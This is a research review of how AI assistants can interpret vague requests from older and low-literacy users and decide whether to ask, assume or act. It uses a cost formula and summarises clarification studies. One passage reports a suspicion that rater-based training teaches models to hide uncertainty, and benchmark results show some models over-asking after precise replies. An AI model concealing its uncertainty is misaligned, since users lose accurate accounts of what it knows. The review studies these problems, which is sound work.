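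"Tongue" is odd enough that an assistant can tell it needs interpreting. "Power going off" is riskier because it makes sense literally, so the assistant could reply with good advice about batteries when the problem is something else. When a user describes what they see or hear without naming a feature, more than one cause may fit. The assistant can check the literal reading against what else it knows. For example, a flat battery is unlikely if the phone has 80% charge and has been on all morning.

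A request can also misuse a real technical term, which is harder to detect because the assistant has to notice that the named feature doesn't fit the rest of the request.

### What kind of answer the person wants

People with a question about a phone can be asking for confirmation, instructions, a location or an explanation. In *A Voice Assistant to Help Older Adults Navigate Mobile Interfaces*, Yu, Parde and Chattopadhyay (2023) asked 19 older adults to think aloud while using 16 apps, recorded 111 questions and sorted them into five types. Sharifi and her co-workers later applied the same five types to their 57 written requests and got quite different results.

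| Type | What the person wants | Example from the think-aloud study | Think-aloud, % | Diary, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | To check that an action is right | "Should I click the 'View Cart' option?" | 38 | 7 |
| Directed informational | To learn how to do a known next step | "How do I find an address on this map?" | 23 | 25 |
| Undirected informational | To find out what to do next | "Which one to choose?" | – | 40 |
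| Navigational | To find a feature | "Where is history?" | 18 | 9 |
| Conceptual | To understand how the app works | "Why is it just processing?" | – | 19 |

In the think-aloud study, undirected and conceptual questions together made up the remaining 22%.

Sharifi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the setting. In the think-aloud study, a researcher was present, so participants could easily ask for reassurance before tapping a button such as "View Cart". People are unlikely to send a message asking that if the reply may take hours. Using a voice assistant in the middle of a task is more like the think-aloud study, while a typed message to a chatbot may come after several failed attempts. Developers who train or test an assistant on one kind of request could therefore prepare it badly for the other.

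Age may also affect the questions people ask. Yu and colleagues ran the same exercise with 12 younger adults and found that the older group asked significantly more validation questions and more directed informational ones. A person who asks "Should I click this?" probably wants a "yes" or "no" first, which would be harder to find in a full guide to online shopping.

The grammar of a question doesn't always reveal its type. In a follow-up Wizard-of-Oz study, 15 older adults carried out tasks on two busy mobile websites and could ask a voice assistant for help. One question was "Is there a search function?" A plain "yes" would have been accurate but nearly useless. The hidden person operating the assistant treated the question as a request to be shown where the search function was, and highlighted it on the screen.

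Timing can also help an assistant interpret a question. The researchers counted 41 occasions on which a participant got lost, meaning that they kept choosing features they had already tried or that had nothing to do with the task, and a spoken question followed on 26 of them. If an assistant can see the last few taps, it may be able to work out what the person is looking for and where they have already looked. If someone asks "Where is it?" after three visits to the settings menu, this suggests that they wrongly expect to find it there.

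Undirected questions are the hardest to answer from the wording alone. "Which one to choose?" leaves out the user's goal, which determines the right option. A conceptual question may have a practical purpose. Someone who asks why a payment is "just processing" may mainly want to know whether to press the button again.

### Health questions and rewording

Older people also ask assistants to confirm what they already believe about health. Brewer, Pierce and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Older Adult's Voice Assistant Use*, surveyed 201 people aged 65 and over and found that they used voice assistants for confirmatory health questions, with signs of distrust. Someone who asks, "Flu's gone in a week, isn't it?" wants to know whether that is right, so the assistant should check the belief before basing an answer on it.

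The researchers then interviewed 35 older adults, who used a voice assistant to look into flu, migraine and high blood pressure. Some scenarios started from symptoms and others from behaviour. Participants expected a human-like conversation, which led to breakdowns. They also reworded their questions when the topic was complex. Because the researchers supplied the scenarios, the interviews are better evidence of how people pursue a given health question than of which questions they would ask at home.

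A reworded question gives the assistant more evidence of what the user wants than the first version did. Suppose a man asks, "What's bad for blood pressure?" and then, "What shouldn't I eat with high blood pressure?" He is still asking about blood pressure, but he now mentions eating, which is probably what the first answer missed. An assistant that treats the second question as new may repeat the same general advice.

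People with cognitive impairment say they have to reword web searches more often. Moshfeghi also surveyed 286 people in the UK with an average age of 73. About a third had mild cognitive impairment or early dementia, or were represented by a caregiver. Asked whether they had to reword web searches, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), this group averaged 3.35 and the others 2.94. The impaired group was also less confident about phrasing a search, averaging 3.9 compared with 4.2.

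Only 40 people in the survey used chatbots. The gap in rewording was smaller for chatbots, at 3.58 against 3.36, and not statistically significant, though a real difference could easily go undetected in such a small group. The survey also relied on people's own accounts and recorded no searches, so it shows that some people find wording difficult but not which words cause the trouble.

One person with mild cognitive impairment or dementia commented that "finding the right words isn't always easy", and another that "sometimes I forget mid-search". These comments suggest that such users may leave something they said two minutes earlier out of a follow-up message without meaning to withdraw it. If a woman asks for buses to the hospital on Friday and then types only "what about later", the assistant should still look at Friday's buses.

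An assistant can read too much into a user's words. One focus-group member, a 69-year-old man with no impairment, said AI "gives you what it thinks you want rather than what you think you want". The signs described here are reasons to prefer one reading over another, but the user can still reject that reading.

### Evidence from people with less schooling

None of these studies measured reading ability, and their participants were mostly well educated. The older people who booked appointments averaged 15 years of formal education, and 42% of the people in Moshfeghi's survey had a university degree. Participants in the diary study could send messages in any form but sent only written ones, typically 65 words long. Someone who finds writing difficult would be more likely to phone a relative than to write such a message.

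The studies of low-literacy users in the previous section, including the one by Medhi and colleagues, mostly compared ways of using a service. They provide very little evidence about how these users would word an open request.

The closest evidence comes from *EasyAsk* (Gao, Du and colleagues, 2024), which studied 16 Chinese adults aged 56 to 76. The participants spoke their requests, and seven had not finished high school, including several retired labourers. Schooling is only a rough guide to literacy, but this group is at least more varied than those in the other studies.

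The researchers asked each person to act out asking for help with phone problems, if possible ones they had run into and not solved. They collected 240 requests involving 14 common apps and described the patterns in them. These are some of their examples.

| Pattern | What the person said | What the person wanted |
|---|---|---|
| App missing | "I want to change my profile picture" | To change it in one particular app |
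| Object missing | "I want to collect this", while pointing | To collect virtual coins |
| Reason included | A description of a beautiful park and of friends who should see it | To take a video and send it |
| Screen text repeated | "I want to copy", followed by the whole message | To copy the text |
| Appearance described | There is "a kind of icon" that the person doesn't understand | To remove the icon |
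| Wrong word | "I want to collect videos" | To download videos |

The word "collect" appears twice with different meanings. In Chinese apps it also commonly has a third meaning, saving something to a list of favourites. An assistant that interprets "I want to collect videos" in this third sense might add the video to that list, and the person would discover the mistake only when they tried to watch it offline.

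Several of these requests were clear when the person made them. "I want to collect this" is enough for a helper who can see where the person is pointing, but it is underspecified for an assistant that receives the words without the screen. The easiest sign of missing context for an assistant to detect is probably a word such as "this", "it" or "here" that doesn't refer to anything earlier in the conversation.

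Gao and colleagues built an Android app that supplies the missing context. When the user asks "How to delete it" and touches a floating window, the app records the touch, the current app and the current screen. One language model turns all this into a clear query, and another looks for a matching tutorial. In a test with 18 older adults, the app found the right tutorial in 98.94% of cases. It only had to choose from 578 prepared tutorials, which is much easier than answering any question a person might ask.

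Touching the screen could especially help people who read with difficulty, since they would not need to read out a label or know an icon's name. The test did not measure literacy, so this remains a reasonable guess.

The app also makes requests more general. It turns "I want to return these shoes because I don't like them" into "I want to return this item", since the steps are the same for any item. This works for finding a tutorial, but an assistant that returned the shoes itself would need to know which item to send back, and the shop might ask for the reason. Whether a request is too specific therefore depends on what the assistant will do with it.

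Gao and her co-workers attribute several of the patterns to declining memory or lower cognitive ability. They report no cognitive tests for these participants and had no younger group to compare them with, so other explanations are just as plausible. A person may point at a button because they can't read its label, or because pointing is quicker. Someone who reads a whole message aloud before asking how to copy it may never have learned that phones let you select text.

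Two 68-year-old men, one a labourer who had not finished high school, found it tiring to explain things at length but did so because they feared that helpers would not understand a short explanation. An assistant that shows early on that it has understood might make such long explanations unnecessary.

Users with little schooling could still make clear requests. A 75-year-old woman who had not finished high school and had used a smartphone for two years explained that a stranger wanted to add her on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and that she didn't know how to refuse. She named the app, the problem and the result she wanted. Many people in the diary study gave less information.

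### Spoken and typed requests from people who read little

Low literacy probably affects typed requests more than spoken ones. A farmer who would struggle to type two lines may be able to describe a diseased leaf accurately and in detail over the phone. Her spoken requests are more likely to be incomplete when they depend on something written. She can say that her phone "keeps showing a message", but she may leave out what it says if she can't read it easily. An assistant should not take this omission as carelessness or as a sign that the content doesn't matter to her.

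A typed request from someone who writes with difficulty may be very short and spelled by ear, but neither feature is a reliable sign of low literacy. Hindi in Roman letters, for example, has no spelling standard that everyone follows, so fluent writers also spell the same word differently. A three-word message may come from a fluent reader in a hurry, someone with stiff fingers, someone writing in a second language, or someone used to search engines, where a few keywords are usually enough.

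An assistant therefore has little basis for estimating a person's reading level from a single message, but it can respond to more specific signs. If a man always sends voice notes, or asks the assistant to read its answers aloud, the assistant can reply with a short spoken message. It does not need to judge his literacy to do this, and a spoken reply would suit him equally well if his real problem were poor eyesight.

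Farming and health services in India and Africa could provide much better evidence, since they receive real questions from many people who read little. But a log of what people typed or said is not enough by itself, because researchers also need to know what they meant. The diary study included the conversation that followed each request, which often revealed the missing detail. A farming service could record the same for a sample of consenting callers, along with a short measure of how well they read.

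### Local and traditional words

A transcription error turned "mushroom" into "mosquito", but local vocabulary can cause a similar failure even when the transcript is correct. An older farmer may call a pest or crop variety by a name she learned from her parents, while the planting guide uses the official one. The assistant then finds nothing, or finds advice about something else with a similar name. None of the studies described here measures how often this happens or compares older farmers with younger ones.

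The problem resembles the "screen going dark" for dark mode, but the person in the diary study used a description because they lacked the standard term. The farmer is using an exact term that her neighbours would understand at once but the assistant does not recognise. The assistant should not treat her word as a mistake or silently replace it with the nearest word in the guide. If she also describes the insect or the damage to the leaves, the assistant can use that description to work out which pest she means.

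Misunderstandings over traditional units can be harder to notice, because the figure sounds exact and the assistant may recognise the word but get the quantity wrong. Farmers in northern India often measure land in bighas, whose size varies from place to place. If someone asks how much fertiliser to put on two bighas, the assistant needs to know which local bigha she means, or it may recommend far too much or too little.

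## Deciding whether to ask, assume or act

Suppose the woman with the doctor's appointment tells her phone, "Send Anna the photo from Sunday." She took only one photo on Sunday, but her contacts include two Annas: a granddaughter she messages most days and a former neighbour. The assistant could send the photo to the granddaughter without comment. It could say "Sending it to your granddaughter Anna" and give the woman a few seconds to object. Or it could ask which Anna she means.

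Whether to ask, assume or act depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much trouble a question would cause. Decision theorists treat this as a *value of information* problem, where the value is how much learning something first would improve a decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when AI agents should ask for clarification, traces the idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

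### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the burden a question places on the user. The user may misunderstand the question or the assistant may mishear the answer, so let *e* be the chance that the assistant still does the wrong thing after the answer.

If the assistant acts on its best guess, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the expected cost is *c* + *e* × *L*, because the user always has the trouble of the question and sometimes suffers the loss anyway. Asking is better when

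(*p* − *e*) × *L* > *c*

These figures for the two Annas are invented. The trouble of answering one short question is the unit, so *c* = 1. The granddaughter is the likelier recipient, and the chance that the user means the other Anna is *p* = 0.15. Sending a family photo to the wrong person is 20 times as bad as answering a question, so *L* = 20. If *e* = 0.05, the expected burden is 0.15 × 20 = 3 for acting and 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If *e* rises to 0.10, both come to 3 and asking gains nothing. If *e* is higher than *p*, asking makes things worse however large the loss is.

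A stated assumption takes the user less effort than a question because she can ignore it if it is right. Suppose hearing it adds a loss of 0.3, and she catches a share *q* of the wrong guesses in time. The expected loss is then 0.3 + (1 − *q*) × 3. This is lower than the loss from asking, 2, only if *q* is more than about 43% (46% if each correction also adds a loss of 1). It is lower than the expected loss from acting silently if *q* is more than 10%. The user has to catch a wrong guess before the photo goes out, so the assistant must wait long enough for her to react.

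The table shows the expected trouble from each choice in four situations, again with invented figures. For the slow reader, a question and a stated assumption are each two and a half times as much trouble.

| Situation | Act | Ask | Assume, user catches 30% | Assume, user catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the photo, *e* = 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Send the photo, *e* = 0.10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
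| Send the photo, *e* = 0.05, slow reader | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Only display a photo, *e* = 0.05, *L* = 1 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

In the last row, the woman has said "Show me the photo of Anna." If the wrong Anna appears, she says so and the assistant shows the other one, which is about as much trouble as answering a question. Asking would not be worthwhile even if the guess had only a 50% chance of being right. Since *p* − *e* can't be more than 1, asking is never worthwhile when the loss is no greater than the trouble of asking.

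An assistant can use this to split a request into parts. It can find and display the photo without asking anything, and settle which Anna she means only when it is about to send the photo.

Equivalently, the assistant should ask when *p* is greater than *e* + *c*/*L*. For the photo, this threshold is 0.05 + 1/20, or 0.10. If the loss were 100, because the photo showed a bank letter, the threshold would fall to 0.06. For displaying a photo, it would be 1.05, which no probability can reach. An assistant that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed level, such as 80%, will therefore ask too often about some requests and too rarely about others.

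Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make the same criticism of fixed confidence thresholds, which developers have to tune for each task. Their method instead weighs the expected benefit of each question against the burden it puts on the user. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Its advantage was largest when questions were burdensome.

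Thresholds of this kind have a long history in interface design. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz's version, summarised in lecture slides by Mutlu, uses two thresholds to separate acting, asking and doing nothing. Doing nothing can be sensible when an assistant is volunteering help, but seldom when someone has just asked it for something.

### Questions whose answers change nothing

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula. The value of a question is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the best result it can expect now. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also subtracts a penalty for asking. It adds that a question has no value as information if no answer would change what the assistant believes, what it has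 permission to do or which action is best. For example, if the woman wants to post the photo in a family group that includes both Annas, the assistant doesn't need to know which one she had in mind.

According to the survey, a question can also have other effects, such as showing politeness. The "social" speakers in the appointment-booking study might not mind an extra question, or might even welcome one, so *c* could be close to zero for them.

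A simple rule that evaluates one question at a time can also undervalue a question. Suppose someone asks for a taxi without giving a time or an address. The assistant can't book the taxi with only one of these, so each question seems worthless on its own. The assistant has to consider the two questions together, along with the total burden of asking both.

The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites earlier experiments in which the effect of an interruption on people's work depended on when it came. An assistant's question also loses much of its value after the step it was meant to prevent. For example, if a user wants to send a photo to Anna, asking which Anna she means is of little use once the photo has been sent.

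### Who sets the loss and the cost

The figures for *L* and *c* should reflect what matters to the user. If the woman wouldn't mind her former neighbour seeing the photo, *L* is small, even if the developer thinks she ought to be more careful. Raising *L* because she is old would make the assistant pester her with questions to protect her from something she doesn't mind. But if the loss falls partly on someone else, such as a grandchild in the photo, her view isn't the only one that counts.

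An assistant can't ask a user to estimate the loss from every possible mistake, so developers will probably have to set defaults by type of action, with a high loss for sending, paying and deleting, and a low one for searching and displaying. The user should be able to change these defaults in ordinary words, such as "Always check with me before you send anything" or "Stop asking me about reminders."

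Developers may also have an incentive to let assistants guess when they should ask. An unnecessary question annoys users at once and shows up in their ratings, while a wrong guess may go unnoticed for days. Su and Cardie suspect a similar problem in training, where human raters reward answers that seem helpful. If admitting uncertainty doesn't earn a high rating, models learn to hide it.

Questions take much more effort for some people than for others. A written question takes longer for someone who reads slowly, and a spoken one takes up working memory. Someone who is cooking or has stiff fingers may find answering harder than someone sitting at a desk.

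The same difficulty can make a question more burdensome and a mistake more harmful, so an assistant should not simply ask these users less. In the table, the slow reader is better off if the assistant acts on its guess than if it asks. But if she also has trouble checking where the photo went or getting it back, the loss from a wrong guess might be 40 instead of 20. Her expected loss would then be 6 if the assistant acts and 4.5 if it asks, so it should ask.

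It can also raise *e*. For example, an assistant is more likely to mishear people with dementia, especially when they are choosing between two similar surnames. A better question would lower *e*, but how to word one needs separate treatment.

The catch rate *q* is also uncertain. People often miss recognition errors during a conversation, and someone who reads with effort may skip the line that states the assumption. In the first row of the table, asking is better than stating an assumption if the woman catches only 30% of wrong guesses. None of the studies described here measured *q* for older or low-literacy users, so a developer can't take 43% for granted. An assistant could look for evidence from each user instead, such as whether she has ever objected when it stated a wrong assumption.

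### Estimating the chance of a wrong guess

The assistant also needs a value for *p* to use the rule. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models as a substitute. A request is probably clear if several models give much the same answer, but it may be missing something if their answers differ in meaning.

Yang and colleagues gave each request to five different language models and used software to group the answers by meaning. They then calculated the *entropy* of the groups, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and it is zero if all five fall in one group. The researchers treated a score of 0.45 or more as a sign that the request needed clarifying. With natural logarithms, a four-to-one split gives 0.50, so one differing answer would be enough to reach the threshold.

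Disagreement among the models is an imperfect sign that a request is unclear. The models may disagree about a clear request because the subject is difficult, or they may agree on a wrong answer, for example if all five choose the granddaughter because she gets the most messages. Yang and colleagues therefore had another model judge whether the request lacked essential information, and a further model decide when the two methods conflicted.

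For requests that needed clarifying, a model wrote three candidate questions and simulated the user's reply to each. The researchers kept the question whose simulated reply reduced the disagreement most. They trained one model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 examples made this way, so the finished assistant doesn't need five other models each time.

On three test sets, Yang and colleagues' model decided correctly whether to clarify in 82%, 87% and 65% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, was correct in 56%, 83% and 53%. Even the trained model was wrong on about a third of requests in CLAMBER, the broadest of the three sets. Without choosing questions by how much they reduced disagreement, the share of questions about the right missing detail fell from 55% to 43% on one test.

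Three experts and a group of general users also compared the model's replies with those of other models. In most comparisons, they preferred the model's replies more often than not, though by a smaller margin against larger models. The paper does not break down the general users by age or reading ability.

An assistant could also lower *p* by checking whom the woman usually sends photos to, but that has a privacy cost of its own.

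### How often models ask

Su and Cardie found that language models often recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them. They tested ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but when simply given the questions, they answered directly in over 95% of cases. The models that asked most often, from the Claude family, did so for about 5% of ambiguous questions.

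The gap is real, but these figures overstate how well the models recognise ambiguity, because most models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite problem, recognising only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous questions. The models are also now old, from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

Answering directly may be the right choice for trivia, where a wrong guess does little harm. A reply such as "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn" lets the user see the assumption and correct it. Su and Cardie sorted replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so this reply would count as a direct answer. Their results don't show how many of the direct answers were silent guesses.

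*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* does separate the two. The study tested three AI agents that search the web and write long reports. To show what people leave out, it used two weeks of requests from three junior researchers, who reworded their requests until they got a satisfactory report. In 176 cases, the final wording contained something the first lacked. The first version most often lacked a limit such as a place or period (45%), followed by a precise term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

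They then removed the same kinds of detail from requests in three existing test sets. The table covers the vaguest versions and gives percentages of the agents' replies, as ranges across the three sets.

| Agent | Asks | States an assumption | Shows no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18 | 8–33 | 55–74 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1 | 13–51 | 48–87 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1–2 | 6–18 | 80–93 |

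On one of the test sets, the agents' scores fell by 60 to 65% with the vaguest requests, but their citations supported the reports about as well as before. The agents had written well-sourced reports on something other than what the person wanted to know, and the good sourcing makes that mistake hard to notice.

One request asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score halved. Another request asked how a drug works in "moderate-to-severe" eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" made no difference, because the agent covered severe cases anyway. A clarifying question would have been worth asking only for the first request.

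*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* also found that in three of four comparisons, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, because the agents may have noticed gaps mainly when they were large, and large gaps are harder to fill by guessing. The people in these tests also couldn't object before the agent went ahead, so *q* in the rule was zero. A stated assumption can't help much if the user first sees it in a finished report.

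### When users reply vaguely or refuse

People don't always give a useful answer to a question. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short conversations with six kinds of simulated user, including some who were vague, contradicted themselves or refused to clarify. After each user reply, the model had to either ask again or answer. The table shows how often, in per cent, five of the models chose correctly after the first reply.

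| Model | Precise reply (should answer) | Vague reply (should ask again) | Refusal (should answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 85 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 82 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 96 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 95 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97 | 37 | 73 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models generally ask too little. That fits Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered after most vague replies, but the larger models often asked too much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after most of the precise replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking 85% of the users who had refused.

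The paper also reports that models get worse as a conversation goes on. However, the second-turn scores closely match the accuracy of the first decision multiplied by that of the second (for OpenAI's o3, 72% × 64% = 46%). A second turn seems to have counted as right only if the first was right too, which would lower later scores automatically.

All the opening requests were ambiguous, and the ten models chose to ask in 53 to 89% of cases. That is far more than the 5% Su and Cardie saw, probably in part because these models had to choose explicitly between asking and answering. How often a model asks depends heavily on how developers set up the task.

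An older or low-literacy user who answers a question with "just do it" may have found the question too hard or too tiresome. The user has shown that *c* is high, so the assistant should stop asking. But a mistake would still be just as serious. In the photo example, the assistant could prepare the message to the granddaughter and leave it open on the screen for the woman to send.

Luo and colleagues also built ClarifyAgent, which breaks the decision into steps. It extracts what the user has said, guesses which of the six types the user is, keeps a list of missing or conflicting details, and then decides. This raised the average accuracy of two small models from 58% and 71% to 88%. Such a system could misclassify real people, though. It may label an older caller "off-focus" for mentioning that her daughter is driving her, even though the remark helps to narrow down the time.

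### When more than one detail is missing

Huang and colleagues studied requests that lack up to four facts the model needs. Models almost never treated these requests as complete, but they underestimated how much was missing. When a logic problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly those two facts in more than 40% of cases.

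A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, conversations in which a useful question followed an irrelevant first one yielded enough information nearly as often as those that started well (within five percentage points). Models more often failed by stopping too soon. This suggests that an assistant should check what information is still missing after each answer.

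This test leaves out the burden that persistent questioning places on users. Huang and colleagues treat all questions as equally burdensome, though they note that real ones differ in effort and risk. A fourth question may be fine when a model is solving a logic problem, but it might make a tired person on the phone hang up.

### Questions about photos

People often send a photo with a few words and rely on the photo to show most of what they mean. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 such questions from Korean online communities. One person asked how to remove "this" after taking off a hook. The researchers had a model rewrite each question in full, and three people checked the rewrites. The full version of the hook question asked about the metal fitting left on the ceiling by a white hanger.

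The clearer questions raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48.5% to 56.7%. The small GPT-5 Nano gained the most, from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web helped less than rewriting the question did, since a search can't help much if the model is looking for the wrong thing.

These gains suggest how much an assistant could improve by finding out what the person meant, but asking would probably help less. Some rewrites included the names of things visible in the photo, or a product or game title that the rewriting model had checked on the web, and the person who posted the question might not have known those details. Everyday photo questions may also benefit less, because Choi and colleagues had removed questions that were easy for strong models.

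### Training a model to ask when it should

Telling a model to ask questions doesn't work very well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried this with a small model on questions about financial tables. The model gave worse answers when told to always ask first than when it never asked. When allowed to choose, it asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

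They then trained models with a method called CIGAsk, which works in these steps:

1. The model first learns from about 1,300 example conversations. On its own, this step improved the answers but produced a model that never asked.
2. The model makes five attempts at each practice question. In each attempt, it can ask up to three questions before it answers. Another model, GPT-4o, plays a user who knows exactly what the question means.
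3. Each attempt earns a reward for how closely its final answer matches the correct one.
4. Each clarifying question earns a reward for the usefulness of the user's reply. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and with the reply blanked out, and the reward is based on the logarithm of the ratio. If a reply raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, the logarithm would be about 1.1. The training multiplies this by 0.3.
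5. The attempt gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one, or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns no bonus.
6. The training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The table shows results for the version with 7 billion parameters. The answer score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

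| Version | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous, % | Asks when clear, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Told always to ask | 0.18 | 100 | 100 |
| Told to choose | 0.48 | 33 | 41 |
| Example conversations only | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87 | 26 |
| CIGAsk without step 4 | 0.74 | 76 | 17 |
| CIGAsk without step 5 | 0.74 | 17 | 4 |

The reward in step 5 mainly taught the model when to ask, while the reward in step 4 made its questions more useful. In one practice question, the user wanted a company's "operating loss carryforward" but didn't give a year, and the table covered two. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the original question, and the model answered wrongly. The trained model asked which period the user meant.

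The model asks for clarification on 26% of clear questions, and only about 16% of the questions in this data set are ambiguous. In 1,000 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about six in ten of its requests would be unnecessary. The training also penalises both kinds of mistake equally, whatever is at stake. Li and colleagues recommend adjusting the size of the bonus for each use. An assistant that sends money needs a different balance between the two mistakes from one that looks up figures.

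### Training a model to ask better questions

Pranav M R and colleagues concentrated on what to ask when a user will answer only a few questions. They used image generation because detailed descriptions of photographs already existed, so they could hide part of a description and measure how much of it the assistant recovered. Their training has five steps:

1. One model splits a description into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?"
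2. The software hides between one and 15 details, and a model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant asks one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user who has the full description answers only what it asks.
4. The assistant writes a complete description. Another model checks how many of the hidden details it contains, and that share is the reward.
5. The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and the training reinforces those that recovered more than the group's average. Details that are easy to guess turn up in most attempts, so they make little difference.

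The untrained assistant, Qwen3-8B, recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, and the trained one recovered 78.2%. When they couldn't ask questions, they recovered about 15% and 14%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guessing. When the trained assistant could choose when to stop asking, it asked too few questions and recovered less.

The researchers then tested both versions with 76 people, who had to describe a picture well enough for the assistant to recreate it. The assistant kept asking until the person stopped it or it reached 15 questions. The trained version produced closer matches. People answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained version and 4.90 with the untrained one, and they finished in 440 seconds instead of 534.

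However, each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. In total, people read and wrote 267 words per picture with the trained assistant and 195 with the untrained one. The participants were native English speakers recruited online, and they coped well with the longer questions. For someone who reads slowly or types with difficulty, three long questions could easily be more work than five short ones. Pranav M R and colleagues didn't measure how mentally tiring people found the task. A developer training an assistant for slower readers could subtract from its reward for every word the user has to read or write.

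Almost none of the research on when models should ask involved people chosen for their age or reading ability. Most of it used simulated users or existing collections of questions. Li and colleagues warn that their method learns from annotators' opinions about which questions are ambiguous, so it may work less well for groups who phrase things differently. A model trained this way might ask an older caller unnecessary questions because her request is long and polite, or fail to notice missing information in a short message spelled by ear.

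The simulated users in both training methods also understand the assistant's questions and answer accurately, which keeps *e* close to zero. In the example of the two Annas, an *e* of 0.10 cancelled the whole benefit of asking. A model trained with such users gets no practice at recognising when a user is likely to misunderstand a question or answer it inaccurately.

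## Asking a question the person can answer

Asking the woman which Anna she means helps only if her answer lets the assistant identify the right one. A well-worded question makes that more likely and is often easier to answer.

### Open and closed questions

An open question, such as "What's happening with your phone?", lets people reply in their own words. A closed question offers a fixed set of answers, often just yes and no. Closed questions suit speech recognition because the software only has to tell a few replies apart, but those replies may leave out the information the assistant needs most.

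*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice agent that interviews people with suspected dementia before they see a specialist. It originally asked mostly yes/no questions and requested an example after each "yes". The first five participants gave short replies and only brief examples, so the team rewrote the questions to start broadly and then follow up on details. They also made the agent wait through five seconds of silence before speaking, or ten after harder questions. In the next 30 interviews, patients' replies averaged more than 30 words, compared with 13 when specialists interviewed them. Some of that difference probably came from the longer pauses rather than the new wording.

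An open question helps a medical interviewer get the patient's story, and it also makes sense when an assistant doesn't yet know what kind of problem the person has. But an assistant that is about to send a photo needs just one fact. Once the assistant has narrowed a request to two or three possible meanings, a closed question is easier to answer, especially for someone who has trouble finding words.

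Examples make open questions easier to answer. Breithaupt and colleagues' agent added short prompts such as "while walking or driving" to help people remember. If a patient reported no memory problems, it asked again about everyday signs such as misplacing things or relying on notes. This let people answer again if they had said "no" because "problems with your memory" sounded too general or too serious.

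### When "yes" doesn't mean yes

Some people tend to agree with a question whatever it asks, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey answers across Europe, cites several studies that found it more common among older and less-educated people. Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns*, cite other studies linking it to lower cognitive ability. According to *Survey quality and acquiescence bias*, decades of survey experiments have found it least common among the most educated people.

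These differences are between group averages, so they don't show whether a particular older person means their "yes." *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* found no age or education group that showed any one poor answering habit consistently across surveys. Evidence on telephone surveys is also mixed. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* cites two teams that found more acquiescence by phone than face to face, and a third that found no difference.

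Most of this research concerns opinions, such as whether people agree that life is getting harder. The woman knows which Anna she means, so she has less reason to agree with a wrong suggestion. The risk of mistaken agreement is probably greater with a question like "Are you using mobile data?", because *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* suggests that some people agree by default when a question is new to them or they are unsure.

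Even a moderate tendency to say "yes" can spoil a question. Suppose, for illustration, that there is again a 15% chance that the woman means her former neighbour, and the assistant asks, "Do you mean your granddaughter?" If a third of people who meant the neighbour said "yes" anyway, the photo would go to the wrong person 5% of the time (0.15 × 1/3). If two-thirds did, it would go to the wrong person 10% of the time, which is enough to cancel the benefit of asking.

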